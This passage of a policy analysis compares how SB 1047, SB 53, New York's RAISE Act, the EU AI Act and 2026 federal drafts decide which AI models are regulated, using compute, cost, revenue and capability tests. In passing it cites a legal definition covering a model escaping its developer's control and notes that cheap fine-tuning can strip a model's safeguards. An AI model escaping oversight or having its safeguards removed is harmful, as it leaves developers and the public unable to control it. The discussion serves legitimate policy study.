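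The prediction about leading models was sound. On the assumptions above, Grok 4 would cost at least $350 million to train. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year and the price of computing halves every two years, the cost of those runs would still grow about 3.5-fold a year, and the leading models would move further above the threshold.

Mowshowitz's claim about paperwork is less certain, because it assumes that the larger model was itself exempt. The California Legislature's text of 16 April required this for a comparison with a covered model. The assumption was reasonable in 2024, when nobody had found a hazardous capability. But by September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported dangerous capabilities in one of their own models. If a rival had then trained a slightly weaker model for $90 million, it could not have claimed an exemption by comparison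 with either model.

Under the April text, that rival would have had all the bill's duties if its model met the compute threshold or the benchmark-equivalence clause. After 5 June, it would have had none. The cost threshold therefore mattered most for developers that followed closely behind a dangerous model.

How soon they could follow depends on how fast training methods improve. At the older estimate of a threefold gain each year, a developer could match Grok 4 with 10^26 operations about eighteen months after its release. Defenders would have had that time to prepare, which is a reason to concentrate on the leaders. But a follower may publish its weights even if the leader did not, and the role of cheap open models in the attacks of late 2026 supports Mowshowitz's objection more than the defence.

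### The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning

In August the legislature added a minimum cost of $10 million to the fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a person who spent less than that on fine-tuning was not a developer and had no obligations under the bill.

At first, the $10 million minimum would have excluded hardly anyone. At $2 an hour for an H100, 3×10^25 operations cost $42 million in 16-bit arithmetic and $21 million in 8-bit, so anybody who reached the compute threshold would have spent well over $10 million. The minimum would have started to matter only when 10^26 operations cost less than about $33 million.

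The $10 million minimum did limit what the state could do later, because the Government Operations Agency could change only the compute figure. Without the minimum, the agency could have brought in many startups by lowering the compute figure to 10^24 operations, which cost $1.4 million in 16-bit arithmetic at the same price. With the minimum, lowering the figure below about 7×10^24 would have had no effect on 16-bit runs. Mowshowitz noted another limit, that the same developer had to do all the fine-tuning. If two companies each spent $6 million fine-tuning the same model, one after the other, neither would have reached $10 million.

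The final text of SB 1047 also contained what looks like a drafting mistake. The Legislature meant to divide fine-tuned copies into new covered models and "covered model derivatives", whose risks the original developer had to consider. But a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the text put a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 in neither group.

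This was almost certainly unintended. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and Mowshowitz assumed that the original developer remained responsible for cheap fine-tuning. A court might have corrected the mistake, or avoided it in many cases because a copy combined with other software counted as a derivative regardless of cost. If the court had followed the literal wording, the duties concerning derivatives would not have covered cheap fine-tuning, one of the most common ways to remove a model's safeguards.

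### Four models under three versions

Four hypothetical models show how the changes affected different developers. The first is the most capable model of its time and costs $300 million to train. The second costs $20 million and takes fewer than 10^26 operations, but its developer expects it to match a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations on general benchmarks. The third takes 1.2×10^26 operations and costs $80 million, which is possible in 8-bit arithmetic at $1.90 an hour. The fourth costs $150 million, takes more than 10^26 operations, and only forecasts the weather, so it clearly lacks hazardous capabilities.

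| Model | 16 April | 5 June | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million frontier model | Covered; exempt only if tests after training show no hazardous capability | Covered; same route to exemption, with "reasonable assurance" as the standard | Covered; no exemption |
| $20 million model with equal 2024 performance | Covered by the benchmark-equivalence clause; exemption possible by comparison or after tests | Not covered | Not covered |
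| $80 million model with 1.2×10^26 operations | Covered by its compute; exemption possible by comparison or after tests | Not covered | Not covered |
| $150 million weather model | Covered; exemption very likely, perhaps before training | Covered; exemption still very likely | Covered; no exemption |

From 5 June, the bill no longer covered the second and third models, whether or not they were dangerous. If the $20 million model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer would have had to meet the full duties under the April version, but would not even have had to test for that ability under the June version.

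The frontier model and the weather model were still covered by the bill after 20 June, but they could no longer be exempted. Whether this made a difference for the frontier model depended on what the tests would have found, and by 2026 the test results would probably have ruled out an exemption anyway.

Removing the exemption hurt the weather model's developer most. Under the April text, the developer could have compared its model with a small, plainly harmless general-purpose model that the bill didn't cover. A weather model cannot answer general benchmark questions, so it would have scored lower on every benchmark, and the developer could have claimed the exemption before training began. Under the enrolled text, the developer could no longer avoid the protocol and the yearly audit. The complaint in *Thoughts on SB 1047* that removing the exemption raised costs without improving safety fits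 this case best.

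## The veto and the tests used in later laws

In his veto message to the Senate, Governor Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations used to develop a model or on the system's actual risks, regardless of its size. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

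He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Newsom wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI was developing and that could keep pace with it.

Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom still supported regulating AI. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

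### Whether the deleted clauses would have met the objection

The bill had lost two provisions in June that bore directly on Newsom's complaint, the benchmark-equivalence clause and the definition of hazardous capability. The clause would have covered some of the smaller models he worried about, and capable models trained with far less than 10^26 operations did appear within months of the veto. But the clause would have missed the specialised models he singled out, because it measured general performance, and a small model built to design pathogens might have done badly on general benchmarks. The definition would not have covered those models either, because it applied only to models already covered by the bill.

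The limited duty exemption in the version the Senate passed in May would have answered the complaint that large models faced strict rules even when they did nothing dangerous. It let a developer avoid most duties by showing what its model could actually do, which is close to the evaluation of "actual risks" that Newsom asked for. His criticism was therefore fairer to the final bill than it would have been to the May version.

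No version of SB 1047 took account of where a model was used. That was sensible for deliberate misuse, because an attacker chooses the setting, and a model that summarises emails for one customer can write attack code for another. A test based on use works better when a business or public body puts a model in charge of something important, such as hiring or a power station, because the law can then name the use and regulate whoever chose it.

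To cover small specialised models, the legislature could have made the bill apply to any model able to help cause the listed harms. Every developer, including a university lab with a computing budget of $2 million, would then have had to test its models to find out whether the law applied. A separate, lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data, like the one in President Biden's executive order, would have been easier to apply. Newsom suggested neither approach. He also did not mention that the final bill let a state agency revise the compute figure from 2027, which partly met his demand that the law keep pace.

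### The working group's advice

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025, set out the group's conclusions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted its main passages on thresholds in an analysis the following month.

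The group had reservations about training compute, and suggested that if legislators used it at all, it might work best as "an initial filter to cheaply screen for entities" that deserved a closer look. It still thought compute might be the best measure of cost, because it is difficult to compare developers by dataset size or spending. That counts against SB 1047's $100 million threshold, since the same model could fall above or below it depending on the choice of chip and price index.

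Bommasani and colleagues noted that thresholds differ in how early a developer can apply them, how easily anyone can measure the result and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold can be applied early and measured easily, but it is harder to verify because outside estimates of training compute are often wrong by a factor of two or more. Hazardous capability did poorly on all three criteria.

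The group also agreed with other researchers that no single threshold would suit every purpose. It advised legislators to allow for changes to what a threshold measures as well as to the number. To decide which harms to worry about, it recommended looking at marginal risk, the danger beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. SB 1047's old comparison clause was based on the same idea, with a baseline that included weaker AI models.

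### SB 53: compute for the model, revenue for the company

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

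AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, contains the law's coverage test. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must have broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer".

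Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions, and must not make false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

Revenue is easier to check than the cost of a training run, because companies keep accounts anyway and the figure does not depend on chip prices. Counting affiliates' revenue also stops a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary. But revenue is only a measure of what a company can afford and provides no information about its models. A startup with $5 billion from investors and $300 million in sales could train the most capable model in the world and face only the basic duties. If its sales rose to $2 billion in 2027,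 it would become a large frontier developer in January 2028, perhaps long after releasing the model.

SB 53 covers only general models, so it excludes the $150 million weather model of the previous section, which SB 1047 would have regulated. This addresses Newsom's complaint about harmless large systems. But it also excludes a large model trained only on biological data, even if that model is very good at designing viruses. SB 53 covers neither the smaller nor the specialised models that Newsom had warned about. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require another law.

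Newsom signed SB 53 even though its test for models was again 10^26 operations, regardless of where people used them. But SB 53 imposed much lighter duties. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't prohibit developers from releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remains, or require them to be able to shut a model down. This suggests that Newsom could accept a crude coverage test when the law required less of the developers it covered.

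SB 53 is clearer than SB 1047 about fine-tuning. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer toward a model's compute. If one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with the same amount, the result appears to be a frontier model. It is less clear that either company is a frontier developer, because that definition depends on how much computing power the person "has used, or intends to use", and each company used less than the threshold of 10^26 operations. The same wording protects a small business that makes minor changes to a very large model.

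### From the July text to the law

SB 53 changed considerably between July and September 2025. The table's middle column gives the amendments that the Assembly committee proposed for its hearing on 16 July.

| Feature | Text of 8 July | Committee's amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | Same, counting later modifications | Same as the amendments |
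| Revenue test | None | Above $100 million | Above $500 million, for the heaviest duties only |
| Which of a company's models fall under its safety document | All foundation models, except those it excludes as posing no material catastrophic risk | All, except those it excludes as incapable of posing one | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| "Dangerous capability" | A separate term | A separate term, with thresholds that developers must set and publish | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk; developers still set thresholds |
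| Minimum harm | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same as the amendments |
| Who can change the coverage test | Attorney General | Attorney General | The legislature |
| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |

The committee added the revenue test in response to the working group's doubts about relying on compute alone and took the $100 million figure from a proposal by Anthropic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the later changes in September and explained that they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

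One of these changes removed a provision that answered Newsom's objection better than anything in the final law. Under the July text, a company that had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to consider the dangers of all its foundation models, including small ones. It could have excluded a model that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained how it made that decision. As with SB 1047's limited duty exemption, developers would have decided for themselves which models were harmless. The July text would still have missed small models from small companies, and the enacted law misses those from the largest companies as well.

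The enacted version also gives officials less power to redefine which developers are covered. Under the July version, the Attorney General could have replaced the compute test, starting in 2027, with one based on capability or money, but could not have extended coverage to poorer developers or those well behind the frontier without another law. Under the enacted version, the Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. The working group had asked for a way to change the measure itself, but California can do that only by passing a new law.

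### The harms in SB 53

SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" where SB 1047 used "critical harm". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. SB 53 thus gives a number where SB 1047 said only "mass casualties", but its minimum for damage is twice that of SB 1047, and the developer can no longer be responsible for several smaller incidents that add up to the minimum.

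The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The "expert-level" standard replaces SB 1047's comparison of how difficult the harm would be to cause with and without a model. Because the standard is fixed, a new model can meet it even if older models can give the same help.

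The wording on cyberattacks is much narrower than in July, when a dangerous capability included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". If hackers directed a model through each stage of an attack on an electricity grid and caused $3 billion of damage, this would have been a catastrophic risk under the July text. The final text of SB 1047 also covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack. Under the enacted SB 53, the attack does not seem to qualify, because humans supervised the model. This is a large omission, since people directed most of the AI-assisted attacks known by late 2026.

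### Capability thresholds that developers write

The safety framework requirement brought capability back into California law. In its framework, a large frontier developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for deciding "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It must also describe how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

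The Assembly committee had asked for such thresholds in July because developers already used them. It quoted two examples from the working group. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The committee argued that outside experts could test a model against a published threshold and check whether the developer had reported accurately.

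SB 53 does not specify how dangerous a model must be to reach a threshold. Suppose one company promises extra safeguards once a model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, while its rival promises them only once a model can help an expert make a new one. If both release models that can do the first but not the second, and neither adds safeguards, only the first company has broken the law. The law therefore gives companies some reason to promise less.

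Developers must publish their frameworks, review them every year and justify any important change within 30 days, so journalists and rivals can see when a company lowers its standards. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, which is a tenth of the July figure and small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

The arrangement avoids some of the problems with hazardous capability. A company can specify the user's skill, the target's defences and the tests it will run, none of which SB 1047 specified. It also faces less risk from a jury that later disagrees with its judgment, because the main legal question is whether it followed its own framework. SB 1047 also let developers set their own pass marks, but it prohibited releasing a model if the risk was unreasonable, whatever the protocol stated.

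### New York's RAISE Act

New York started with a law much closer to the vetoed bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, is the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage.

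This version filled several gaps in SB 1047. It counted only the cost of the final training run, so developers did not have to wonder whether to include failed runs and experiments. It also based that cost on average "published" prices, which might have settled some of the borderline cases in the previous section, where advertised chip prices were higher than what customers paid.

The RAISE Act also addressed distillation, which SB 1047 had left out. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, that amount buys about 3.6×10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly a twenty-eighth of the main threshold. However, the duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling another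 company's model would have made a frontier model but had no duties. The distillation clause mainly stopped the biggest developers from releasing small copies of their own models without safeguards.

Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the act imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

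The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced almost the whole text of the RAISE Act with definitions copied from California: a foundation model, 10^26 operations, $500 million in revenue and thresholds that developers set for themselves. It removed the cost test, the distillation clause and the ban on risky deployment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

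New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and an office in the Department of Financial Services may add reporting requirements by regulation. From 2028, this office must report every year on developments in the field and recommend any changes to the law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still listed that date in November.

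### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to combining the two kinds of test. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American figure, so it covers many more models.

Compute is the default test, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the regulator can also consider the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost, time and energy of training, and benchmarks and evaluations of what a model can do. It can also consider a model's reach, measured by the number of registered end users or by whether at least 10,000 businesses have registered to use it. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a model that may pose systemic risk even if it falls below the numerical thresholds.

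This meets Newsom's objection about smaller models better than any American law does. A regulator could add an efficient model like DeepSeek's to the systemic-risk group because of its capabilities, without first requiring every small developer to test for danger. It does not fully meet his objection about specialised models, since the systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose ones. The number of business users is also a poor guide to where a model is used, because it counts florists and hospitals equally.

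The EU's approach makes it harder for developers to predict how the rules will apply. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed 10^25 operations, but not whether officials will later find a smaller model too capable. SB 1047's benchmark-equivalence clause created similar uncertainty and left developers to resolve it themselves.

### What each test measures, who applies it and when

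The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the laws that followed. The amended RAISE Act uses the same tests as SB 53.

| Law | What decides coverage | Who applies that test, and when | Who judges the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Compute and its market price | The developer, at the start of training | The developer, before release, under a legal standard of unreasonable risk |
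| SB 53 (in force) and amended RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Compute and generality for the model; revenue for the company | The developer, from the start of training; revenue every year | The developer, before release, by thresholds it sets itself |
| RAISE Act as signed (since replaced) | Compute and its market price, or distillation from a frontier model; the company's total spending on compute | The developer, once it has trained a model | The developer, before deployment, under a legal standard of unreasonable risk |
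| EU AI Act (in force) | Compute by default; capability, reach and other criteria as alternatives | The developer for compute; the regulator for the alternatives, including after release | The regulator can designate a model because of its capabilities |

The laws differ in which of the previous section's four hypothetical models they cover. The $300 million frontier model falls under every law, though SB 53 imposes its main duties only if the company's revenue is high enough. The $80 million model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations cost too little to fall under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, but it is covered by SB 53, which has no cost test. The weather model fell under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, but it is outside SB 53 and the EU's rules because it is not general.

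A $20 million model that performs as well as a much larger one falls outside SB 53, as it would have under the versions of SB 1047 from June 2024 onward. But at $2 an hour for an H100, $20 million buys about 1.4×10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so the EU would probably presume that the model posed systemic risk. If the model fell slightly short of the EU's compute threshold, the regulator could still designate it for its performance.

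### Federal proposals in 2026

Congress has considered replacing the state laws with national rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI.

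*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The draft would move the final judgment about danger from the developer to the government, which neither SB 1047 nor any of the state laws did. Officials would face the same measurement problems as developers but would not profit from a favourable result. By the end of September, Congress seemed unlikely to act on AI's main dangers before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

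The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, relies most heavily on capability. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, and it would pause the development of advanced AI. A single test of capability would determine both whether the act applied to a system and whether that system was too dangerous to exist. The bill has not become law.

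In November, the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the definition covers systems people already use. Abilities such as planning or writing software develop by degrees, so any list of traits runs this risk unless it sets a limit for each one. SB 1047 avoided the problem in 2024 by setting a compute threshold that no known model had reached.

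The objection is stronger against a ban than against a law like SB 1047. If a safety law covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has to pay for tests and paperwork, whereas a ban would make the model illegal. Supporters of a pause on advanced AI may accept that some current systems would be banned, but they would still need a definition that lets developers determine which ones.
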